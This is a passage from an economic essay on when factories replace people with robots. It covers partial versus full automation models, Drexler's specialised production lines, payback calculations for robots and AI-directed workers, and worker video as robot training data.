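Repair is hard to automate because it combines most of the difficulties above. A robot that changes a worn bearing has to diagnose the fault, reach into a cramped space, loosen a bolt that may have rusted and notice if something else is wrong. Few repairs are exactly alike, so there is little data on each. FANUC sells monitoring software that predicts failures but doesn't carry out repairs. It lets a plant replace parts at a convenient time and run with fewer people on call.

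Engineers can reduce the repair work done inside a plant by designing machines with parts that robots can swap. A robot could then replace a whole motor unit instead of rebuilding the motor in place, and people could repair the broken units in a central workshop that serves many plants. This would remove people from individual plants long before the wider system could do without them.

Safety rules matter most where robots and people share a space. Industrial robots usually work inside fenced cells because they keep moving when someone gets in the way. Amazon's Vulcan robot works in an area without people, and the company gave warehouse staff a vest that makes other robots slow down when the wearer comes near. Cutting the power makes a fixed arm safe, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over, possibly onto somebody. Companies therefore have to show that a humanoid can sit or kneel safely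 before it shuts down, and that its software reliably detects people nearby.

A plant with no people in it avoids most of this. A floor where a few workers move among many robots is the hardest arrangement to approve, and gradual automation would produce that. A firm might prefer to move workers out of one building or hall at a time and keep them in another. AI-directed labour and autonomous production would then grow side by side in the same company, but on separate lines.

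Component supply will matter more later than it does now. Today's supply of precision reducers is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Humanoid production was about 16,000 in 2025, and if it doubled every year, it would not exceed that supply until 2030. Robot arms use similar reducers, so a boom in arms could cause a shortage sooner, and new reducer factories could delay it.

### Building the plant around the machines

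In many conventional automation projects, the robots are a small part of the cost. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a large new car assembly line can cost $10 million to $60 million and take years to build. In a custom project at an existing factory, fitting the robots into the plant can cost four to six times as much as the robots. That work covers building the cells, programming the controls, connecting the conveyors and testing everything together. If it costs five times as much, halving the price of the robots lowers the total by only about 8%.

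AI could cut the larger part of the cost in two ways. A general-purpose robot could work where a person does now, using the same tools, which would avoid much of the building work. Or AI could make the custom work cheap by designing the production line and writing its control programs. Even if a firm could pay for either, it might not want to.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, expects simple, specialised machines to matter more than humanoid robots. In *Toward deep automation*, he argues that humanoids are too costly, clumsy and slow for mass production, and that factories already do most of their work with simpler machines. He imagines a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots that each make whole products, or a line of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion and pass the product on. If every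 motion took equally long, both would finish products at the same rate. But if each simple device cost a hundredth as much as a robot and worked ten times as fast, the line would produce 1,000 times as much for the same money.

Factories make only some products this way, because somebody has to design and build all the special devices, which pays off only for products made in huge numbers. Drexler thinks AI will remove much of that obstacle by designing the machines and programming the tools that cut their parts. As an early sign of this, he cites a Chinese company that says AI helped it redesign a chess-playing robot arm and brought the cost down from about $40,000 to $1,000. Assembling these machines would still take adaptable hands. He calls automating such work "among the most challenging and least important aspects of automation", since a factory assembles a production line once and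 then runs it for years.

Reliability limits this kind of factory as well. If each of 1,000 devices in a row worked 99.9% of the time, only 37% of products would reach the end without a stop. If each device failed once per million motions, the line would stop about once every 1,000 products. Simple machines can be that reliable because they repeat one motion on identical parts, but that also means they can't handle a bent or missing part. Changing the product may also require new devices along much of the line.

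Drexler's argument is convincing for brackets, which plants stamp by the thousand with machines that already work as he describes. It is less convincing for repair, construction and small-batch manufacturing, where each job differs from the last. Rivière and Denain mention a related view, that manufacturers have already automated repetitive work and have few jobs left that only a skilled worker can do. They add that more general robots could still make automation practical for smaller firms that can't justify a custom production line.

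If Drexler is right, the date when robots match human hands matters less for mass production than the earlier formula suggests. AI would need to be very good at engineering, and it might reach that level at about the same time as it becomes able to plan a whole factory's work. Autonomous production of simple goods could then begin soon after AI direction did. People would probably install the first autonomous production lines, following instructions from the system that designed them, and keep repairing them for some time after press operators were no longer needed.

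## When does a firm keep people in the process?

Even when a robot can do a job, a firm can leave the work to people, automate part of it or automate all of it. Partial automation is often attractive because machines usually master the easy part of a job long before the rest. People working under AI direction could keep a share of physical work permanently if firms stay partly automated. If those firms later automate fully, the mixture of people and machines will be temporary, though perhaps long-lasting.

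### Why the last few per cent cost so much

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for tasks in which a worker classifies something by looking at it, such as checking a bracket for cracks. In the model, a firm pays to train an AI system and pays more for a more accurate one. That accuracy determines how much labour the system replaces.

Each further gain in accuracy costs a firm more, because adding training data, training time or model size helps less each time. For a simple yes-or-no task, Li and colleagues estimate that a small system would replace about 80% of the visual labour. A model 20 times as large, trained for five times as many steps on four times as much data, would replace about 91%. Gaining those 11 percentage points would take roughly 100 times as much computing for training.

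To convert accuracy into labour saved, the model measures how much uncertainty the AI system removes. Suppose a bracket has one of eight equally likely faults. An inspector can identify the fault with three yes-or-no questions. If the AI system narrows the eight possibilities to two, one question remains, and the system has done two-thirds of the work. The general formula for the share of visual labour replaced is

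$$r = \frac{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{AI}}}{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{req}}},$$

where $H_{\text{task}}$ is the uncertainty before anyone looks, $H_{\text{AI}}$ is what remains after the AI system has looked, and $H_{\text{req}}$ is what remains after a competent worker has finished, since people make mistakes too. When the system is as accurate as the worker, $r$ is 1 and the firm needs nobody for the visual part of the task.

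The firm's total cost is then

$$C(a) = \left[1 - \delta\, r(a)\right] L + K(a),$$

where $L$ is the cost of doing the whole task with people, $\delta$ is the visual share of the work, and $K(a)$ is the cost of building and running a system with accuracy $a$. The firm keeps improving the system as long as the next gain in accuracy saves more labour than it costs. If that holds all the way to human accuracy, the firm automates the whole visual part. If the cost overtakes the saving earlier, the firm stops there and people do the rest. If no system would save enough to cover its cost, the firm automates nothing.

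The conversion from uncertainty to labour is the weakest step. It relies on psychological experiments in which people took longer to choose when there were more possibilities. That probably fits quick decisions on a screen better than work in a car-parts plant, where an inspector has to pick up a bracket and turn it over however little uncertainty remains. Partial automation may therefore save less labour in physical jobs than the formula suggests.

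### One plant or twenty

Suppose the car-parts plant spends $1 million a year on inspectors, or $5 million over the five years an inspection system lasts. It can choose among three systems, whose prices are invented. The table adds each plant's share of the development cost to the pay of its remaining inspectors. For simplicity, all the inspectors' work is visual and the systems cost nothing to run.

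| System | Labour replaced | Development cost | Five-year cost if one plant pays | Per plant if 5 share | Per plant if 20 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | $5.00m | $5.00m | $5.00m |
| Basic | 80% | $3m | **$4.00m** | $1.60m | $1.15m |
| Better | 91% | $4m | $4.45m | **$1.25m** | $0.65m |
| Near-perfect | 99% | $8m | $8.05m | $1.65m | **$0.45m** |

A plant that pays for its own system should buy the basic one and keep a fifth of its inspection labour. If 20 plants share the cost, each should use the near-perfect system. Moving from 91% to 99% costs an extra $4 million and saves each plant $0.4 million, so the upgrade pays only when more than ten plants share its cost. A plant half the size, acting alone, should automate nothing, because its inspectors cost $2.5 million and the basic system costs $3 million.

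Machinery is harder to share than software. If every plant also had to spend $1.5 million on arms and cameras, the basic system would cost a single plant $5.5 million in total, and the plant would do better to keep its inspectors. If a supplier then offered the near-perfect system to 20 plants, the cost per plant would be $1.95 million, and the plant would go straight from no automation to almost full automation.

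### Eleven per cent or nearly everything

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. To find out how accurate a system would have to be, they surveyed 3,778 people in 2023 about how often workers make mistakes on these tasks. They call the respondents domain experts, but they recruited them through an online survey platform and required only some work experience and familiarity with the occupation. They used the language model GPT-4o to estimate how many separate decisions each task involves, and researchers checked its answers.

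If every firm had to build its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for 10.8% of this visual work, measured by pay. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for 2.4. Only large firms would automate any of the work, and more than 99.99% of firms would automate none.

When firms share systems, the worthwhile share rises to 96.7% with one system per task for each industry group, and to 99.6% with one for the whole economy. Full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points of that 99.6%. Even then, the affected work accounts for less than 4% of all American pay, because computer vision covers only a small part of what people do.

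These results fit badly with Li and colleagues' own conclusion that partial automation is "often the economically rational long-run outcome". Partial automation is the main outcome only if each firm keeps building its own systems. It can also leave people very little work. Where an industry group shares a system and partial automation is cheapest, the average system does 93.4% of the visual work, leaving 6.6% to people.

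The result for single firms depends heavily on the engineering cost of about $3.5 million per system over five years. This figure comes from an IBM project that built software for forecasting, not inspection. To recover this cost, a firm paying $60,000 a year per worker would have to replace the full-time work of about a dozen people. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the cost by nine-tenths, replacing one or two people would be enough.

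### Every hand-off takes time

The model also leaves out the cost of passing work between people and machines, and this cost favours full automation. Suppose a robot takes each bracket from the press, a worker files off the rough edge in 20 seconds, and another robot packs it. A robot would need 30 seconds to do the filing. If passing the bracket to the worker takes eight seconds and passing it back takes another eight, using the worker takes 36 seconds. If a second of robot time costs the same as a second of the worker's time, the plant should give the filing to a robot, even though the worker files faster.

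Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build a whole theory on a similar idea. In their model, production is a series of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step, or AI can do it and a person can check the result. The firm can also group neighbouring steps into a chain, in which AI does all of them and a person checks only the last. If any step goes wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is

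$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n},$$

where $t$ is the time one check takes and each $q$ is the AI's chance of getting a step right.

Their main example has three steps, which take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes (the unit is arbitrary). The AI gets them right 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives only the last one to the AI, and production takes 35.4 minutes of human time. If it chains all three, the AI completes the whole chain about a quarter of the time, but checking each attempt takes four minutes, so the expected human time is 15.6 minutes. The AI does the middle step, despite doing it badly, because bringing in a person there would take more human time overall.

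Chaining at such low success rates makes sense for drafting a report, where a failed attempt wastes only the time it takes to notice it. In a factory, a failed attempt can also ruin the part. If each failure in this example also wasted material worth more than about seven minutes of a worker's pay, the chain would be the more expensive choice. Machines used in physical production therefore need to be much more reliable before long chains save money.

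The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Similarly, one hard-to-automate job in the middle of a production line, such as separating parts that have hooked together, could keep people working on either side of it. Engineers who move or remove that job may be able to automate several others.

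Because of chaining, steady progress in AI can produce sudden changes in how a firm organises work. In an example with one easy step and one hard one, human time starts at 14 minutes and falls slowly to about 10.3 as a score for AI quality rises from 0.5 to 0.92, because only the easy step uses AI. Just above 0.92, chaining the two steps takes less human time than keeping them separate, and by 0.99 human time is down to 4.5 minutes.

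The evidence for this theory comes mostly from office work. Demirer and colleagues used records of which job tasks people bring to Anthropic's Claude and found that, controlling for the type of work, a task was four to six percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before or after it did. Chains of adjacent AI tasks were short, averaging 1.45 steps. In a catalogue of business processes, workflows with scattered AI-suitable steps used AI less, but the effect was not clear in the broader data on occupations. These findings are correlations, and we can infer little from them about how strong the effect would be in a factory.

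### When one weak step spoils the product

A different argument explains why the remaining people can become more valuable for a while. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. For example, a gearbox with one badly fitted bearing is worth little, however well the mechanic did everything else. The title comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

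When a machine takes over one task in such a job, the worker has more time for the others. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* includes the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine sorting and can think harder about difficult diagnoses. The gain can be large enough to justify using a machine that is worse at its task than the worker was. Suppose a gearbox comes out right only if a mechanic does four tasks right. If the mechanic gets each right 90% of the time, 66% of gearboxes come out right. Machines then take over two of the tasks and get each right 88% of the time. If the mechanic, with twice as much time for the other two, now gets each right 97% of the time, 73% of gearboxes come out right.

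Better machines raise the value of the last human task at first and then destroy it. Suppose machines do three tasks, each with success rate $m$, and a worker does the fourth with a success rate of 99%. If a machine took over that task too, the share of good gearboxes would fall by

$$m^3(0.99 - m).$$

If a good gearbox is worth $100, the worker adds about $6 per gearbox when $m$ is 50%, $10 when it is 74%, and less than $2 when it is 97%. A firm that pays the worker $5 per gearbox would keep the worker until $m$ reached about 93%.

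This agrees with Gans and Goldfarb's finding that workers' total income can rise under partial automation. But higher pay also gives the firm reason to replace the worker sooner. If the worker used this strong position to negotiate $8 per gearbox, the firm would switch when the machines reached about 87%. Gans warns that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes a credible option.

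### How the last workers can leave at once

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes partial automation in a motor factory. One operator used to run a machine that dips circuit boards, solder the motor cables by hand and inspect the finished motors. A robot took over the soldering, and the operator kept the inspection. In 324 operations, the operator found two cables that the robot had failed to insert properly, and took about 47 seconds to fix each. The change raised the estimated output of that production stage by 81–99%, but the output of the whole process by only about 5%, because the stage accounts for about a tenth of the time needed to make a motor.

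The robot's failures cost almost nothing because the operator was there anyway. A firm in this position has little reason to pay for a more reliable robot, so the arrangement could last for years. The firm also gains little from automating inspection alone if the operator still has to look after the dipping machine.

Suppose the operator costs $60,000 a year and has two tasks left, and a machine for either task costs $40,000 a year. Automating one task saves no wages because the operator is still needed for the other, and automating both costs $80,000, so the firm does neither. When the price of each machine has fallen by 30%, to $28,000, the two together cost $56,000, so the firm buys both and the operator leaves. The number of workers did not change while prices were falling.

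Gans and Goldfarb reach the same general result, that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. The chaining model can't show the last person leaving the process, because every chain in it ends with a person checking the result. But the same logic applies to that check once a machine can do it reliably, and removing the last person from a building also saves the cost of walkways, heating and much of the safety equipment. Telephone companies could dispense with many of a city's operators at once when they switched on an automatic exchange.

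Large firms can avoid some of these jumps by combining what is left of several jobs. If 100 production lines each need a person for half the day, the plant can employ 50 people who move between them, and then 40 and 30 as the machines improve. Remote operation would let firms do the same across many plants. Firms are therefore more likely to remove people suddenly from small plants, or where the remaining tasks need someone close by at all times.

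### Does partial automation last?

The case for lasting partial automation depends on several things not changing. Li and colleagues hold wages and output fixed, allow only for a steady fall in computing prices, and assume that a firm trains a separate vision model for every type of decision. But general-purpose models already spread most of their training cost over a huge number of users. Li and colleagues note in a footnote that very large models would "trivially achieve full automation" of reasonably complex tasks in their setting. They leave such models out because most industrial tasks are simple and don't need them, but a firm that can rent a large model cheaply has no reason to train a small one.

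Cheaper development has the same effect as sharing the cost among plants. In the inspection example, a 95% fall in development costs would make the near-perfect system the best choice for a single plant, as if 20 plants had shared the original cost. Accuracy would still get more expensive near perfection, but the added expense would be too small to matter much to the firm.

Falling costs could also make partial automation look more permanent than it is. If development costs halved, the plant in the example would move from the basic system to the better one. A plant half its size, which had automated nothing, would now buy the basic system. As large firms moved on to full automation, smaller ones would adopt partial automation, and national statistics might show a steady share of it even though few firms stayed partially automated for long.

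Some reasons to keep people don't depend on the price of AI. Robot arms, grippers and sensors still cost money at every site. A firm may want a person who can take responsibility for a dangerous decision, and customers or regulators may insist on one. A firm may also keep people for rare tasks, because it would have to bear the whole cost of teaching a machine to repair, say, a 40-year-old press that exists in only one plant. General-purpose robots that learn a new task from a few hours of recordings would weaken this last reason, but probably not soon for repairs that differ each time.

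Partial automation is therefore most likely to be temporary in common, repetitive jobs such as inspecting and packing brackets, where thousands of plants can share the same software. It could last much longer in repair, construction and small-batch work, which may matter for economy-wide growth if people remain essential there. Workers in these jobs also face a new problem almost every day and have the most use for an AI system that can explain what to do.

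## Would AI-directed workers speed up the robots or delay them?

AI-directed workers could both speed up the adoption of robots and delay it. They could build robots faster, and recordings of their work could help train robots. But AI direction also makes people more productive, so a robot has to do more to be worth its price. A firm that expects capable robots soon may also decide that directing people is not worth the expense.

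### People as robot builders

Shulman's account in the 2023 interview with Patel begins with a shortage of robots and robot hands. The industry makes only hundreds of thousands of robots a year, and some of the better ones cost about $50,000. Manufacturers make few robot hands, partly because the software to control them is lacking, so the hands are especially expensive. People already have hands, so Shulman would have AI systems coach many people by smartphone to build robots.

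The car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year and earns more than $2 trillion, while the industrial robot industry earns tens of billions. Shulman estimates that car plants could make a billion human-sized robots a year if they switched to making robots and produced the same total weight of machinery. That is roughly consistent with the weight of 60 million cars, which at 1.5 tonnes each would supply 90 kg per robot. As a precedent, Shulman cites the conversion of American factories to military production in the Second World War, which took several years without help from AI.

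A billion robots a year is probably far too high for the early years. Shulman acknowledges that robots cost more per kilogram than cars, although he expects AI to remove most of the wage bill. The car industry's $2 trillion would buy only about 67 million robots at $30,000 each. That is still more than 20 times the three million a year that Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach by the end of 2030.

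Shulman's account implies overlap, because robots are one of the main things the AI-directed workers make. More people move into robot factories while the number of robots rises, and each robot they finish slightly reduces the need for their labour. Shulman's timetable of less than a year is hardly a substantial period. The slower figures allow much more time. If each robot replaced three people, 67 million robots a year would replace 200 million workers a year, and matching the world's two billion physical workers would take ten years.

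That calculation leaves out robots that build robots. If people build $h$ robots a year and the existing robots can double their own number in $d$ years, the time needed to reach a total of $N$ is

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{N\ln 2}{h\,d}\right).$$

Suppose people build three million robots a year and robots double their own number every year. The total reaches 300 million after 6.1 years. If AI direction triples what people build, it takes 4.6 years. That saves only about a year and a half, because robots build most of the later robots either way. Workers matter far more if robots can't yet build more robots without them. If people had to build every robot, the same threefold gain would cut the time from 100 years to 33.

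### Work that trains its own replacement

Workers can also help robots by doing their ordinary jobs. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which all work leaves behind data that machines can learn from. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Without any sharing of data between tasks, a machine's productivity at task $i$ is

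$$\psi_i = f_i\,D_i^{\,\eta},$$

where $D_i$ is the data built up from doing that task, $f_i$ measures how useful the data are, and $\eta$ is a number between zero and one that sets how quickly the benefit of more data diminishes. With $\eta = 0.2$, the value in their illustrations, doubling the data makes a machine about 15% more productive.

People start with the advantage in tasks with little data. But doing those tasks produces more data, until a machine can do them more cheaply. Farboodi and colleagues say that labour "trains its own replacement". This happens most reliably when tasks are complements, because production then still depends on the tasks that people do. If tasks are very easy to substitute, firms may instead use most of their machines for work they already do well, and the other tasks may never build up enough data. Sharing data between tasks prevents this, and if data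 from every task help with every other, even indirectly, machines eventually take over nearly everything.

While the stock of machines stays fixed, the share of tasks left to people can shrink very slowly. In the long run, it is proportional to $t^{-\eta/(1-\eta)}$. With $\eta = 0.2$, the exponent is $-0.25$, so the share halves each time the elapsed time $t$ grows 16-fold. If people did 20% of tasks in year 10, they would still do 10% in year 160. In one of the simulations, automation is fast until machines do about 95% of tasks, then slows. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but they are more useful elsewhere.

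This long tail depends on the stock of machines staying fixed, and robot factories would remove that limit. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy in their model build more machines, growth becomes explosive. The model therefore gives reason to expect lasting partial automation only where robots remain scarce.

The model also keeps human productivity constant, so it leaves out AI direction. Suppose direction doubled what people produce in an hour while wages and machine prices stayed the same. A machine would then need to be twice as productive to compete, which takes 32 times as much data with $\eta = 0.2$. The workers would also generate data twice as fast, but that would offset only a small part of the increase. If $\eta$ were 0.5, doubling the machine's productivity would take four times as much data.

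On these assumptions, AI direction would delay automation. But the model also assumes that all work leaves usable data, and in a real factory nearly all of that data is lost. For example, nobody records how an operator seats a die. A headset that coaches the operator would record this all day, and those recordings could affect the timing of automation more than any change in how fast people work.

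### Cameras on workers' heads

Firms can record workers without AI directing them, and some already do. In 2025, Build AI released 100,405 hours of video of manual work. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the video came from 14,228 workers wearing head-mounted glasses in factories and other industrial settings. By comparison, 50 people took a year to collect the 350 hours in DROID, a well-known set of robot recordings.

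Later collections cover more kinds of work or are much larger. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,124 hours recorded by 12,227 people with phones on their heads, 83% of it in workplaces. One clip shows a watchmaker oiling and assembling a movement, although manufacturing and assembly make up only 5.4% of the total. The startup Memories.ai says its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing its platform, and it wants ten million by March 2027 (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). The robot maker Figure also pays people to film everyday tasks. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the industry in China is mobilising large numbers of people to collect robot training data.

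This video seems to improve robots' performance. Ma and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then gave both the same further training on robot demonstrations. They report that the model trained on human video had a success rate 52.5% higher than the other in familiar conditions and 90% higher in unfamiliar ones. Human video shows far more places, objects and movements than robot recordings, which may explain why it helps most in unfamiliar conditions.

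More video also keeps helping, though with diminishing returns. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) found that success on four real-robot tasks rose with each increase in video, up to 7,831 hours, with the amount of robot data held constant. In *EgoScale* (2026), prediction errors fell by about the same amount with each tenfold increase between 1,000 and 20,000 hours. In the largest test, Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours. *ZEGO* (2026) reports that increasing the video from 1,000 to a million hours raised DYNA-2's average score on 14 robot tasks from 20% to 53%. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, went from 0% at 100,000 hours to 90% at a million, according to topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. Dyna Robotics designed and scored these tests itself.

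The score rose by an average of 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in video. If that pace continued, which nobody has shown it would, a score near 100% would take about 19 billion hours of video. Gig workers could hardly supply that much, but about nine million full-time workers wearing cameras could record it in a year. This is the best reason to think AI-directed labour would add substantially to the training data that existing programmes will collect anyway.

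The type of video matters as well as the amount. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that robots learned more from clips showing a complete action, with a detailed description, than from uncut recordings or clips with two-word labels. AI direction would produce such clips almost automatically. When the system tells the operator to fit a die and then checks the bracket, one recording contains the instruction, the movement and the result.

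Yuan and colleagues also found that more human video improved robots' predictions of how the wrist should move from place to place, but didn't consistently improve their predictions of wrist rotation or finger movements, which matter a great deal in factories. They suspect the causes are differences between human and robot bodies and errors in tracking hands on video. Increasing the human video from about 18 hours to about 1,850 raised success in simulated kitchen tasks only from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. DYNA-2's success with the key suggests that far more video may help with finer work, but a robot that threads bolts will probably also need recordings of robots doing it.

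One plant can't supply all the training data either. If all 720 people who make and move parts in the car-parts plant wore cameras, they would record about 1.4 million hours a year, more than the million or so used for DYNA-2. But much of it would show the same presses and brackets. Amirian and colleagues cite research in which robots coped better with new situations after training in more places and with more objects, while extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Robots would therefore learn faster if AI direction spread thinly across many industries than if a few plants adopted it completely.

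Workers may object to being filmed. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in the Indian city of Karur for $90 a month. She had worn a camera three times, and nobody had told her that the recordings would train robots to do her job. AI-directed workers would wear cameras all day, so their employer would get the recordings without asking for anything extra. Workers who understood the value of the recordings could demand a share of it or hide their best tricks from the camera.

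Overall, training data make it more likely that the two will arrive side by side. Robots can improve while AI direction is still spreading, and each new workplace adds useful examples. But existing programmes also make it easier to skip AI direction, because workers can wear cameras while still taking orders from a human boss. In one year, only about 5,000 full-time workers could record the ten million hours that Memories.ai wants.

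### How long until a robot pays for itself?

AI direction could delay robots by making people better value. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. It saves its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. More generally, the number of hours a robot must work to pay for itself is

$$T = \frac{P}{w}\cdot\frac{k}{s},$$

where $P$ is the price of the robot, $w$ the hourly cost of a worker, $k$ the worker's output per hour compared with today's and $s$ the robot's output per hour compared with today's worker. If AI direction doubles human output at the same wage, $k$ is 2 and the payback time doubles. If the robot also works at half human speed, $s$ is 0.5 and the payback time doubles again.

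| | Work around the clock | One 40-hour shift a week |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's figures | 6 weeks | 25 weeks |
| AI direction doubles human output | 12 weeks | 50 weeks |
| The robot also works at half speed | 24 weeks | 100 weeks |
| Installation also costs five times the robot's price | 2.7 years | 11.5 years |

Binder's six-week figure holds only for a workplace that needs the job done 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. Many small plants run only one shift. Installation makes an even larger difference in the table, which uses a figure typical of custom projects in existing factories. Half speed also overstates how fast most of today's robots work.

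Upkeep and electricity would lengthen all of these payback times, but a firm with round-the-clock work would probably buy a robot whether it took six weeks or 24 weeks to pay for itself. Directing workers with AI changes the decision mainly where the payback time is already close to the longest a firm will accept.

AI direction also helps robots in one respect. Better planning keeps a robot supplied with parts just as it does a person, so only the improvement in people's own work makes them harder to replace. In the middle estimate above, AI direction made individual work 1.5 times as productive and firms 1.6 times as productive. If the firm's gain applies equally to robots, the payback time rises by half, from six weeks to nine. And if the cost of a given amount of robot work halves every $H$ years, the resulting delay is

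$$H\log_2 k.$$

With $k = 1.5$ and costs halving every two years, firms would buy robots about 14 months later than without AI direction. If costs halved every year, the delay would be seven months.

Low wages can delay robots far longer. Kirubakaran earns roughly 40 cents an hour, so a $30,000 robot working around the clock at her speed would take almost nine years to pay for itself. Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, an Indian company that sells this kind of training data, told NPR that he expects robots to cost more than people in India. So workers in poor countries could train robots that mostly replace workers in rich countries, and keep their own jobs longer.

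### When hands become scarce

AI direction could also raise wages by making manual labour more valuable. A robot's payback time depends on the labour cost per unit of output. If output per hour and the wage both double, the payback time doesn't change. If output per hour doubles and the wage triples, it falls by a third, from six weeks to four.

Whether a plant runs short of workers depends on its orders. Suppose AI direction doubles what each of the 720 people in the car-parts plant can make. If orders rise by 30%, the plant needs only 468 of them. If orders triple, it needs 1,080. Orders for brackets may grow slowly, while orders for robots and the machines that make them could grow very fast. Binder expects investors to bid up machinery prices and construction workers' wages during a robot boom.

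In a real labour shortage, calculating a robot's payback from the wages it saves understates the case for buying it. A plant that can't fill a job loses everything the worker would have produced, which may be worth much more than the wage. Although labour in India is cheap, Shankar's clients there already want robots for jobs that few people will take, such as tapping rubber trees, dusting remote solar panels and removing the stems from chillies.

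American farming offers two tests of how employers respond when workers become scarce. The first began in 1927, when levees on the lower Mississippi broke and flooded 26,000 square miles. Many Black farm workers left for northern cities, partly because of abuse in the relief camps. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compared flooded counties with similar ones nearby that stayed dry. In the flooded counties, the Black population fell and stayed lower, and farms gradually adopted more machinery and other capital.

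Much of that machinery already existed. Farming with tractors took about 30% less labour than farming with mules and horses, but southern planters had hardly used them. One reason, according to research that Hornbeck and Naidu cite, was that planters still needed many people to pick the cotton. They hired workers on annual contracts to have them at harvest, so a tractor that saved labour in spring saved little in wages. The same problem could delay robots in a plant that still needs its operators for one task.

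The landowners did not welcome the change. They tried to keep their workers, sometimes by force, and modernisation didn't come with higher land values. The workers' labour was cheap partly because racial violence and restrictive laws made it hard for them to leave, so modern employers may behave differently. But the case shows that employers with enough cheap workers can go years without buying useful machines.

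The second test came in 1964, when the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought in Mexicans for seasonal farm work. The government hoped that excluding almost half a million of them would improve pay and employment for American farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, found no detectable effect on farm wages or employment. Farmers adopted methods that needed less labour and changed which crops they grew.

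This result weakens the idea that a shortage of manual workers must raise wages before robots spread. If suitable machines are for sale, employers may buy them quickly enough to keep wages from rising much, but otherwise they have to compete for workers. AI direction could therefore raise manual wages while robots remain poor or scarce, though much of the upward pressure on wages might disappear once good robots arrived.

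Both farm studies examine a loss of workers, while AI direction would make existing workers produce more. By the same logic, it should slow the spread of robots in industries with steady orders, because each plant would need fewer workers. That makes a sequence, or at least a longer first stage, more likely in those industries. In fast-growing industries, plants could still be short of workers despite the extra output from AI direction, which makes overlap more likely.

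### Is it worth directing people for only a few years?

A firm that expects robots soon has to decide whether AI direction will pay off before they arrive. Suppose the car-parts plant spends $10,000 per worker on cameras, sensors, software connections and production lost during the change, and then $2,000 a year to run the system. Each worker costs $60,000 a year. If AI direction raises output per worker by a fraction $g$ and orders stay the same, the investment pays off after

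$$\frac{10{,}000}{60{,}000\,\dfrac{g}{1+g} - 2{,}000}\ \text{years}.$$

| Gain in output per worker | Years to pay off |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11.7 |
| 10% | 2.9 |
| 17%, as in the Indian textile plants | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.6 |
| 140%, from the middle estimates for workers and firms | 0.3 |

The costs are invented, but the pattern is fairly robust. With a gain of 25%, the system pays for itself in a year, so a firm that expects the larger gains should direct its workers with AI even if robots are only a year or two away. If it expects a gain of 5%, it should probably wait. The modest savings from warehouse software suggest that many firms could reasonably expect a gain that small today.

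Installation also takes time. If the plant needs two years to get the system working and get managers to use it, a 17% gain pays off about three and a half years after the decision. Such a plant would skip AI direction if it expected robots in three years and adopt it if it expected them in five. If the plant is unsure when robots will arrive, the possibility of a long delay is a strong reason to adopt AI direction. A plant that thought robots were equally likely to arrive in one year or in nine would lose its investment in the first case but get seven years of benefits in the second.

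Investments that make room for more workers take longer to pay off. Shulman roughly estimates that a factory is used for ten years and equipment for five. He points out that if a factory has to earn most of its return in the first year instead of over ten, its yearly cost rises about tenfold. A $20 million hall costs $2 million a year over ten years but $10 million a year over two. Robots could use the same hall, so only things that people alone need, such as a training centre, would lose all their value to the firm. Likewise, a worker who expects robots in five years has little reason to begin a four-year apprenticeship, though a few weeks of AI coaching would still be worthwhile.

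Some of the spending on AI direction would remain useful after the workers had gone. Software that tracks every order, die and machine in the plant could also direct robots. If $6,000 of the $10,000 carried over, the firm would have to recover only $4,000 before the workers left, and a 17% gain would do that in about seven months. Directing people would then be a step towards running the plant with robots, so firms would be less likely to skip it.

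Firms may also wait for cheaper robots. A robot with a payback time of $T$ years saves a fraction $1/T$ of its price each year. If its price is falling by a fraction $d$ a year, a firm gains by waiting a year when $T$ is greater than $1/d$. With prices falling 30% a year, that means a payback time of more than about 3.3 years. A plant that runs round the clock would buy at once on any of the figures above, even with costly installation, while a one-shift plant facing an 11.5-year payback would wait and use AI to direct its workers in the meantime.

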